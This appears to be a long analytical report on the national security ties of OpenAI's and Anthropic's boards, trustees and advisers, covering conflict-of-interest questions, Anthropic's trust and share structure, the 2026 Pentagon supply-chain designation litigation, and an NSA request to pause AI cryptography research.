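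Suppose the committee is considering a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and Ballistic has invested in a start-up that charges companies to find such flaws. If the committee delays the model, the start-up avoids a strong competitor for several months. If the committee allows a release only to selected testers, and the start-up is one of them, it gains an advantage over its rivals. If everyone gets the model at once, the start-up may lose its business. Nakasone would have an indirect interest in all three outcomes, and because that interest could favor either delay or release, nobody could detect a bias from his vote.

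There is no public evidence that any of this has happened, or that he has favoured WitnessAI or Ballistic at OpenAI. His outside work may even be useful, because people who sell security to companies hear early about new ways AI tools leak data. It is also unclear how much money is at stake. Start-ups usually pay directors in shares, and the number he holds would matter considerably.

No public recusal rule covers any of these roles. The duty of loyalty applies to Nakasone as it does to any director. OpenAI said in March 2024 that it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, but it did not explain when directors must recuse themselves. The only recusal OpenAI has announced for a committee member is Christiano's, which restricts his work for the government.

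OpenAI's customers cannot read which of Nakasone's outside payments the board has examined, as Amazon's shareholders could each year for Alexander before the board judged him independent. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, as ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported. A company that goes public must describe transactions worth more than $120,000 in which a director has a material interest. That would reveal a large contract between OpenAI and WitnessAI, but not a discussion that Nakasone should have stayed out of.

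The Foundation could easily do better by publishing each committee member's outside roles and a count of recusals. This wouldn't address Nakasone's tie to the NSA. *The New York Times* reported in December 2026 that the agency had asked OpenAI to pause its research on cryptography. Nakasone presumably has no financial interest in his former agency's requests, so an ordinary conflict-of-interest policy would let him vote on them.

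### From a ban on military use to targeting

OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. That month, The Intercept reported that the company had deleted those words but kept its ban on using its services to develop weapons. OpenAI said that some national security work fit its mission and that it was already developing cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

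In December 2024 OpenAI partnered with Anduril, an American maker of drones and other weapons, to combine its models with Anduril's data on hostile drones. The purpose was defensive, but the work was much closer to combat than software for finding security flaws. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million for prototype AI tools, and in February 2026 the company agreed to provide its models on classified networks.

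In July 2026, OpenAI published *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* with a set of principles for such work. David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, helped run the process that produced the principles and gave his independent judgement. He was another former security official involved in deciding OpenAI's limits, this time as an adviser.

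In the principles, OpenAI rules out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without proper human judgement, and help in evading the law. It does not rule out offensive military operations or the selection of targets, though it promises closer review of systems that automate much of the targeting. It says human judgement does not require a human to decide on every action. Under that wording, a commander could authorise drones to attack armoured vehicles within a set area for two hours and let the system choose the individual vehicles. OpenAI maintains the principles are consistent with the February agreement, which bars the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons.

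In a reply to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) said its policies had long prohibited automating high-stakes national security decisions without human review. This describes one rule fairly but omits that the policy once excluded military use altogether. Elsewhere, the company acknowledges that its approach has changed, which it attributes to better models and safeguards and to new threats.

The principles give the Safety and Security Committee no role. OpenAI plans to judge proposals through a separate process and share the decisions within the company as a kind of case law. The committee's power to stop a dangerous model does not obviously extend to a safe model that the Pentagon wants to use in a dangerous way. Nakasone still votes on the Group's board, where he could influence a large defence contract.

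### Dan Driscoll

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI named Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, to the new post of senior counselor for national security modernization. He is a former security official but not an intelligence veteran, and unlike Nakasone he has no vote. His job is to advise executives, work with allied governments and help staff understand what military institutions need.

Driscoll's last full day at the Pentagon had been 2 September. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, links his departure to widely reported clashes with Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, over promotions and how far to modernise the armed forces. Driscoll gave no reason in his public post. Reuters did not report his start date, supervisor, pay or projects at OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Names Dan Driscoll to National Security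 Role, Reuters Reports* (2026).

Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg that the appointment continued OpenAI's practice of hiring senior officials to strengthen its business with the government, and that it could raise concerns about conflicts of interest. One such concern is that Driscoll, while in office, promoted cheap drones and urged the Pentagon to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own, a change that helps companies like OpenAI. Many reformers wanted the same thing, and there is no sign that he had OpenAI in mind, but the two-month gap makes it hard for outsiders to be sure.

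The law allows all this. Driscoll may not lobby his old department until September 2027, and section 1045 probably bars him from lobbying about defence until September 2028, but he can still explain to OpenAI's staff how the Army chooses software. The emphasis on allies is also convenient, because the rules on contacting the US government do not cover meetings with the British or Japanese defence ministries.

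His quarrel with Hegseth makes it less likely that OpenAI was simply seeking access to the top of the Pentagon, since someone who had left on good terms would have been better for that. The quarrel might even be a liability, given how the president treated companies that employed Chris Krebs and Lisa Monaco. OpenAI may have been more interested in his knowledge, his contacts abroad, or his usefulness under a later defence secretary.

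### Whether the appointments came before the strategy

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI drops its ban on military use |
| June 2024 | **Nakasone joins the board** |
| December 2024 | Partnership with Anduril |
| June 2025 | Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million |
| February 2026 | Agreement for classified networks |
| July 2026 | Principles that allow some targeting work |
| November 2026 | **OpenAI hires Driscoll** |

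OpenAI clearly had its strategy in place before it hired Driscoll. When he arrived, it already had a contract, a classified agreement and a written policy, and it created his post to develop that business. Nakasone's case is less clear because most of the defence work came after he joined, but OpenAI made the decisive policy change, lifting its ban, while he was still running the NSA.

Other developers moved towards defence work without having a former NSA director on their boards. In November 2024 Meta opened its models to American national security agencies, and Anthropic announced a partnership with the defence software company Palantir. Competitors that take the same step within weeks of each other probably have shared reasons, such as better models, a willing customer and fear of losing the market.

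Section 1045 barred Nakasone from lobbying the Pentagon until 2026, a period that includes both the Anduril partnership and the 2025 contract. He could still advise OpenAI privately on either, and his presence may have reassured officials who had served under him, though neither would leave a public trace.

Nakasone is more likely to have influenced the cyber business. OpenAI said in 2024 that he would help it learn how AI could strengthen cybersecurity, and in 2026 it was providing cyber tools to allied governments, many of whose security services had worked with him. Still, OpenAI could not have sold those tools until its models became good at finding software flaws, and by September 2026 they were good enough that governments would have asked any developer with similar models for access.

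## Anthropic: the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the national security advisers

Anthropic's national security figures have served as trustees, who choose most of the company's directors, or on an advisory council that has no vote. In October 2026, its directors were two founders, an investor and three business executives, none of whom had made a career in security or intelligence. OpenAI, by contrast, gave Paul Nakasone a vote on its board.

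### A shareholder with nothing to gain

Directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the public interest against profit, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. If every shareholder wants a financial return, directors have little incentive to act for anyone else. In 2023 Anthropic gave this as its reason for creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a shareholder that cannot make money from its shares.

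The trust has five seats. Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose new trustees themselves, in consultation with the company. The trust owns a single Class T share, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic wanted the trustees to think about rare and extreme decisions, such as making sure that its leaders protect future models against theft by foreign states, and did not expect them to interfere in ordinary business.

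The trustees gained this power in stages. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), they were to appoint one of five directors at first and eventually three. The board later grew to seven. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now formed a majority. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, concluded that the company had "kinda" kept its promise.

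The trust's appointees held a majority on the board for about a month. Jay Kreps, a software executive whom the trust had appointed, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026). The trust's three remaining appointees were Narasimhan; Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft who worked in the White House during Trump's first term. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom the investors had elected.

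### The founders' share

Anthropic first described its full voting structure publicly when it prepared to sell shares on the stock market, which requires American companies to file a registration document, called an S-1, with the SEC. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of shares, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how they work.

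| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
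| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. The founders win it no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 per cent of the company, so the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. They hold just over half of the general vote.

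Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, has the same division of power on its cover. The only change there to the share classes was that Anthropic now planned to create the employees' class just before the sale closed instead of on closing. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026), and the shares began trading on 19 November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

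Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F vote. If three favoured selling the company, three opposed it and one was undecided, the Class F votes would split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the ordinary shareholders would decide. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

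Because the trust can elect most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, where it is listed, so it may opt out of some requirements for independent directors (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Public investors therefore depend more than usual on the trustees and founders to watch each other.

### If the trustees and the founders disagreed

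Neither side can simply outvote the other, because their special shares count in different elections. The result therefore depends on what the dispute is about. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding the two powers as if they were percentages of the same vote.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who would probably prevail |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model or signing a defence contract | Managers, supervised by the board | The founders, unless a majority of directors overruled them |
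| Dismissing the chief executive | The board | The trust, if it had filled its seats and its directors agreed |
| Electing the other directors | The general vote | The founders |
| A merger or a change to the company's charter | The board approves it, then shareholders vote | Whichever side wanted to block it |

Anthropic states in the S-1 that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they could not forbid Dario Amodei from releasing a model they considered unsafe. They could advise against the release and explain their concerns to the directors they had chosen.

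If the board then voted with all four of the trust's directors in place, they could stop the release by four votes to three. With one seat vacant, the vote could be three to three, and the chief executive breaks ties under the pre-listing rules that loops describes. By leaving the seat empty for months, the trustees gave Amodei the deciding vote in any such dispute.

The directors elected by the trust might also side with Amodei, since they do not take orders from trustees. But the trustees could remove them and elect others, who could dismiss Amodei. He could not break a tie about his own job, because the casting vote does not apply where he has a conflict of interest. The founders' 50.1 per cent would not protect him directly either, since shareholders do not vote on who runs the company.

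The trust therefore has the formal power to win the most serious kind of dispute, but it would need the staff to accept the result. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 and used it, but nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave and he was back within five days. Anthropic's trustees would face the same danger, and they would also have to find up to four credible people willing to join a board during a public fight.

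The trustees could also be less cautious than the founders. If the government pressed Anthropic to drop a limit on military use, the founders might refuse, and the trustees might think refusing was bad for the company or the country. The trustees could then elect directors who would order the managers to drop the limit. There is no sign that the trustees have considered this, but the possibility is the best reason to care about a trustee's ties to the Pentagon.

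### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and did not want to be stuck with a design that failed. In 2023 it expected the trustees to agree to most changes to the trust, but it also included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders make changes without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power.

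Zach Stein-Perlman argued in a 2024 forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, that these provisions might leave the trustees with no real power. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders did not know how large the supermajority was. If a few big investors could reach it, the trustees could act only as long as those investors approved. He also noted that the company and some groups of shareholders could enforce the agreement against the trustees. The trustees could be powerless without anyone having acted in bad faith, because it is hard to write a document that lets a few outsiders resist people with billions of dollars at stake.

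Several things have changed since he wrote. The trust appointed a majority of the board, though only briefly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic made the trust agreement public with the S-1. Amazon and Google, the sort of investors he might have worried about, mainly hold non-voting shares. After the listing, outside shareholders together have at most 49.9 per cent of the general vote, so they cannot reach a supermajority of it without the founders.

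The power to overrule the trust has therefore moved towards insiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company for as long as their share lasts, and can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If he is right, the employees would decide a serious dispute between founders and trustees.

It is hard to predict how employees would vote. Many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they might back trustees who wanted to delay a dangerous model. But the founders hired and lead them, and a long delay would probably reduce the value of employees' shares. According to Rijo, employees who leave for a competitor, even in protest, also lose their Class E votes.

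A paper from Harvard Law School, written before the S-1 and described by Fortune (2026), judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but considered the tension between Anthropic's mission and its investors unresolved. The paper drew attention to the investors' power to end the trust. That power has a legitimate use, because four or five trustees who answer to nobody could make a terrible mistake. But it would protect the public better if the managers whom the trust is meant to check had no part in using it.

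### Nine trustees in three years

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Only the chairman, Neil Buddy Shah, is still there.

| Trustee | Background | Time on the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Former director of IARPA; head of the RAND Corporation | Until December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | Until April 2024 |
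| Kanika Bahl | Head of the development charity Evidence Action | Left by October 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Head of the charity Effective Ventures US | Left by October 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | Since June 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court judge | Until August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since summer 2026 |
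| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | Since October 2026 |

Matheny is the only intelligence veteran on the list. From 2015 to 2018 he ran the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds ambitious research for the intelligence agencies. He later worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House, and in 2022 became head of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. He left the trust three months after Anthropic announced it, to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. The government would have had reason to doubt RAND's advice on regulating AI if RAND's head was also choosing directors for an AI developer.

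Fontaine is a former security official but not an intelligence veteran. He worked at the State Department and on the National Security Council staff, and advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy. His think tank, the Center for a New American Security, takes money from defence contractors and technology companies. Anthropic announced his appointment the day after it introduced a set of Claude models for national security agencies. Shah said Fontaine's experience would help Anthropic deal with the effects of powerful AI on global security.

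Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). His move raises a different question about independence, because a trustee who owns no shares may still hope for a job at the company. There is no evidence that this affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee, and his knowledge of law and diplomacy makes him an obvious candidate for the post. But the government makes some of its officials wait before they accept pay from a contractor, and a similar rule for trustees would burden Anthropic very little.

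### Whether security expertise displaced safety expertise

An alignment researcher left the trust in 2024, and the next new trustee was a national security specialist. The list of trustees only partly supports the impression that one kind of expertise replaced the other.

The trust has lost its expertise in AI safety. Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, had spent his career on the subject, and Matheny had founded a research centre at Georgetown University that studies AI and security. Robinson's charity belonged to effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard AI as a threat to human survival. None of the four trustees serving in October 2026 had made a career of AI safety, although Anthropic's S-1 still lists it first among the trustees' fields of expertise. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

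The trust's national security expertise has not grown much in the same period. The trust had one specialist in 2023, Matheny, and has one now, Fontaine. Stubbs adds a little because he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defence. The other new trustees were a judge and an economist.

The trust had two vacancies when Fontaine joined and still has one, so the trustees could have appointed both him and a safety researcher. They have had more than two years to replace Christiano with someone from his field. They may have tried and failed, because many of the best candidates work for Anthropic or its competitors, or own shares in them.

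The gap matters less if trustees only need to choose sensible directors, and Anthropic employs many safety researchers who can brief them. But those researchers work for the managers whose decisions the trustees may have to question. At Theranos, eminent directors relied on the founder to tell them whether the technology worked. None of the three directors chosen by the trust had worked in AI safety, so they would be in much the same position. The trustees could help considerably by filling their own vacancy and the one on the board with people who can read a safety evaluation and recognize what it leaves out.

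### The advisory council

On 27 August 2025 Anthropic announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council with 11 members. They advise the company but have no vote and no power to appoint anyone. Reuters reported that their work would include finding valuable government uses for AI in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research, and helping set standards for security, ethics and compliance.

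Three members were intelligence veterans. David Cohen had been deputy director of the CIA, Dave Luber had led the NSA's cybersecurity work, and Christopher Fonzone had been general counsel of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Patrick Shanahan had been acting secretary of defence, and Jill Hruby and Lisa Gordon-Hagerty had each run the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. The council also included two former senators, the Republican Roy Blunt and the Democrat Jon Tester. Fontaine also joined, less than three months after he became a trustee.

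Fontaine's double role weakens the separation between oversight and advice. As an adviser he helps Anthropic find government work, and as a trustee he helps choose the directors who decide whether to accept it. This would not matter much for a contract to summarise documents. But if the board had to decide whether a military use was too dangerous, he would be judging the directors' handling of business he had helped develop.

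Some council members had other employers. Shanahan was chief executive of Spirit AeroSystems, which made fuselages for Boeing and did defence work, and Blunt worked for a lobbying firm. The disclosure rule for directors' transactions does not cover outside advisers, so investors might not learn whether Anthropic did business with a council member's employer.

Cohen had left the CIA seven months earlier. The cooling-off rule barred him from lobbying the agency until January 2026, but he could immediately tell Anthropic what the agency's analysts needed. Tester had until recently chaired the Senate subcommittee that writes the defence budget, and could not lobby Congress until 2027. Someone like Tester could have been useful to IronNet, which based its forecast on defence money that had not arrived.

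As at OpenAI, the former officials on Anthropic's council joined to develop a national security business that already existed. Before forming the council, Anthropic had announced its partnership with Palantir in November 2024, introduced its models for national security agencies in June 2025, and won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July. The council's connections did not stop the Pentagon from designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026.

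### Whether Anthropic belongs to the security establishment

Jacob Davis criticized Anthropic in a November 2026 article for Jacobin, a socialist magazine, titled "Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment". Much of what the company has done fits that description. It has sold models for classified work, and some of its advisers ran agencies that buy such models. It also consulted on the appointment of a new trustee who had spent his career in national security circles.

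Anthropic argues that it needs these people because of what its technology can do. When Cuéllar became a trustee, Shah said in a statement Anthropic published that AI was becoming a defining factor in competition between states and that the trust needed people who understood it. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* measures the company against five goals, one of which is that AI should strengthen democracy and global stability. The trustees wrote the report's closing commentary.

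The company's case for these advisers is strongest on theft and weapons. Luber knows how foreign services break into networks, and Hruby and Gordon-Hagerty know what information about nuclear weapons a model must never reveal. Most of that knowledge is secret, so outsiders would find it very hard to acquire any other way. The case is weaker for the former senators and for Shanahan, whose experience is more useful for winning contracts than for preventing a catastrophe. Anthropic asked the council to find government uses, so it was evidently looking for customers as well as protection.

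Davis's phrase could mean that Anthropic sells to the security agencies and recruits from them, which is true. It could also mean that the company does what they want, but the evidence for that is much weaker, since the Pentagon is unlikely to have designated an obedient supplier a risk. Former officials may still have influenced smaller decisions that never became public. Outsiders would find it just as hard to see that an adviser had talked the company out of a dangerous contract as that one had talked it into signing. Anthropic could help by publishing a yearly list of the government uses that it turned down after its council reviewed them.

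## Government demands in 2026: the Pentagon, the NSA and the two developers

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its last two limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems. Later that year the NSA, which is part of the same department, reportedly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause research on breaking codes, and all three seem to have done so. OpenAI and Anthropic both had former security officials to consult, so the two cases give some idea of how much such people can do when the government applies pressure.

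### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon was already using Claude on classified networks, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work, but its contract still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept that wording. Amodei refused on 26 February. These dates come from the appeals court's later opinion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

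Amodei argued publicly that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, because agencies can buy records about Americans that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. If an agency bought a year of phone location data for ten million people, a team of analysts could follow a few hundred of them, but a model could write a page about each of the ten million, naming the person's home, church and doctor. This might not break any law, and if it didn't, Anthropic could not object under a contract for any lawful use.

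The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, but objected to a supplier making the rule. Congress, the courts and the military's own regulations already limit what commanders may do, and officials did not want a company to add limits that its staff might interpret differently in the middle of an operation. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. But the Pentagon could have bought its AI from someone else, and Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

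Hegseth's department had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei pointed out that the government could hardly treat Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

### Two designations under two laws

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He made the formal finding on 3 March. Three days later his chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, by 2 September. The formal finding was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to MeriTalk, it stopped contractors from using Claude on defence contracts but not elsewhere.

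The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might tamper with the product | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Contracts it can affect | Defense Department | Potentially all federal contracts, with related provisions |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
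| Result | Judge blocked it in March; court found it unconstitutional in August | Court upheld it by 2–1 in September |

A Lawfare article written soon after the designation found only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers, in September 2025. It argued that the designation went beyond what the law allows and that Hegseth's public remarks would hurt the government in court. It also conceded that Claude raised some real concerns about whether the Pentagon could rely on its supplier.

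### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation on 26 March, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public position, and called it an "Orwellian notion" that an American company could become a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government. In August the California court held that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

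The Washington court took a different view from the start, refusing in April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they described that harm as financial and contained, and weighed it against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

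Berg's *Anthropic Slams Hegseth's Security Risk Label At DC Circ* (2026) reports the company's main argument that the designation was retaliation for refusing to supply technology for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer argued at the May hearing that Hegseth should have tried something less drastic, and that the government could simply not buy Claude if it did not meet its needs. The government maintained that the California decision was irrelevant because it concerned a different action under a different statute, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

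On 25 September the Washington court ruled for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude in its systems was a security risk of the kind the law covers. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that the risk came from Anthropic's ability to influence its own models.

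The argument has some force because Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, and a buyer cannot tell from a model's weights how it will behave in every situation. A supplier that disapproved of a mission could, in principle, train the next version to do that kind of work badly. The Justice Department had made a similar argument about TikTok's code. Anthropic replied that it could not alter or switch off a model already running on the Pentagon's networks.

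However, every AI developer can influence its models, so by the majority's reasoning OpenAI and Google are risks too, and the Pentagon's real reason for singling out Anthropic must be that it had refused a contract term. The majority's position is easier to defend under section 4713, which covers tampering by "any person", than under section 3252, which requires an adversary. This difference may partly explain why the government won in one court and lost in the other.

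On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even where nobody has shown hostility or a bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The law normally gives a supplier 30 days to respond, though an agency can act first if there is an urgent national security need. Anthropic received an email about the finding on 4 March but, according to its brief (Anthropic, 2026), did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, 16 days after its date.

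The court had not decided on rehearing by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing would not necessarily restore Claude to the Pentagon's systems, since the department could still choose not to buy it.

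### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the evening of 27 February, hours after Anthropic's deadline passed. The agreement allowed the department to use OpenAI's models on classified networks for all lawful purposes, the wording Anthropic had refused. Yet OpenAI also announced limits that sounded much like Anthropic's. According to EconoTimes, it ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions.

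The contract language OpenAI published shows how both could be true. One clause barred the models from independently directing weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not forbid them. The clause therefore mostly committed the Pentagon to following rules it already had, whereas Anthropic's prohibition would have applied even where those rules allowed the use.

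OpenAI answered this objection by saying that the contract referred to the rules as they stood at the time, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by rewriting its policy. It also relied on technical controls. The models would run only in the cloud, OpenAI would keep its own safeguards, and cleared OpenAI staff would be involved. A model in a data centre cannot easily fly a drone whose radio link the enemy is jamming. But it can analyse the drone's video and suggest the target, so this protection is much better against full autonomy than against heavy reliance on AI.

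Sam Altman admitted within days that the announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI and the Pentagon then added a ban on intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data, which was one of Amodei's main concerns. Altman also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a further change to the contract. OpenAI agreed to this exclusion even though it had a former NSA director on its board.

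The terms also undercut the majority's reasoning in the Anthropic case. OpenAI kept control over its safeguards and ran the models itself, so it had at least as much power as Anthropic to change how they behaved in government use. The Pentagon accepted this from OpenAI, which had agreed to any lawful use, so it evidently cared less about a supplier's technical power than about whether the supplier claimed a right to refuse.

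### What the former officials did

The former officials on Anthropic's advisory council had no vote on the Pentagon's terms, and their advice to the company is private. They could presumably have told Amodei how the department would react to a refusal. But Hegseth, a political appointee who had never worked with most of them, made the demand himself and gave the company three days to answer. Former officials tend to know the career staff and the usual procedures, and that knowledge is less useful when a cabinet secretary personally takes over a contract dispute.

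Former officials with no post at Anthropic were more visible. In March, 22 former military leaders filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the California court. They included former secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and Michael Hayden, who had led both the NSA and the CIA. They accused Hegseth of using government power to punish a company that had displeased him. Their support probably carried more weight because Anthropic was not paying them, and a company cannot secure such independent support by appointing former officials to a council.

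Microsoft also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. When the government acted against SentinelOne a year earlier, almost no large company would comment. Microsoft had more at stake this time because it sells to the Pentagon and uses Claude in its own products. A court brief is also a safer way to disagree with a president than a press statement.

OpenAI's most prominent defender was Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, who had worked at the White House, the Pentagon and the Justice Department, and in the intelligence community. She argued publicly that how a company deploys a model matters more than the wording of its contract, since a model available only through the cloud cannot go directly into a weapon. Her argument reflects expertise and is stronger than a promise that the Pentagon would behave well, but she was responsible for the business she was defending.

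Mulligan also spoke on a panel about developers' guardrails and government authority. The National Security Institute's *AI on the Battlefield* lists Charles Cleveland, a retired major general who now works for Palantir, among the other speakers. Jamil Jaffer, who had spent six years as a senior executive at IronNet under Keith Alexander, moderated. Mulligan and Cleveland had both moved from government to companies that supply it, while the other two panellists came from a think tank and a consulting firm. Anthropic, whose refusal had started the debate, had no speaker on the panel.

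Anthropic turned to one of its trustees, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to repair relations. He has managed its dealings with the US government since August (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*). The designation was still in force in September, when the court upheld it.

### The request to pause cryptography research

Anthropic continued to deal with intelligence officials despite its dispute with the Pentagon. By the summer it was discussing cryptography with the NSA, which reports to the defence secretary who had called Anthropic a risk. The talks concerned what Anthropic's models had discovered and did not require the NSA to use Claude.

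Modern encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to create and very hard to solve. RSA, one of the most common methods, is secure only as long as nobody can quickly find the two large prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a much longer one. A good enough mathematician might find a shortcut, and by 2026 AI models had become very good at mathematics. In July Anthropic published improved attacks on a signature method called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither attack threatened systems in use.

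The unpublished results worried officials more. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the work.

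| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Summer | Developers privately report their progress to the government |
| October | Anthropic puts its cryptography research on hold, by one account |
| November | Google's research stops; OpenAI tells staff to keep its models away from code-breaking problems |
| 2 December | The NSA publicly urges a faster move to new encryption |
| 3 December | *The New York Times* reports the request to pause |
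| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI publish a joint statement |
| 7 December | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering wider restrictions |
| 8 December | The NSA denies that it is slowing AI |

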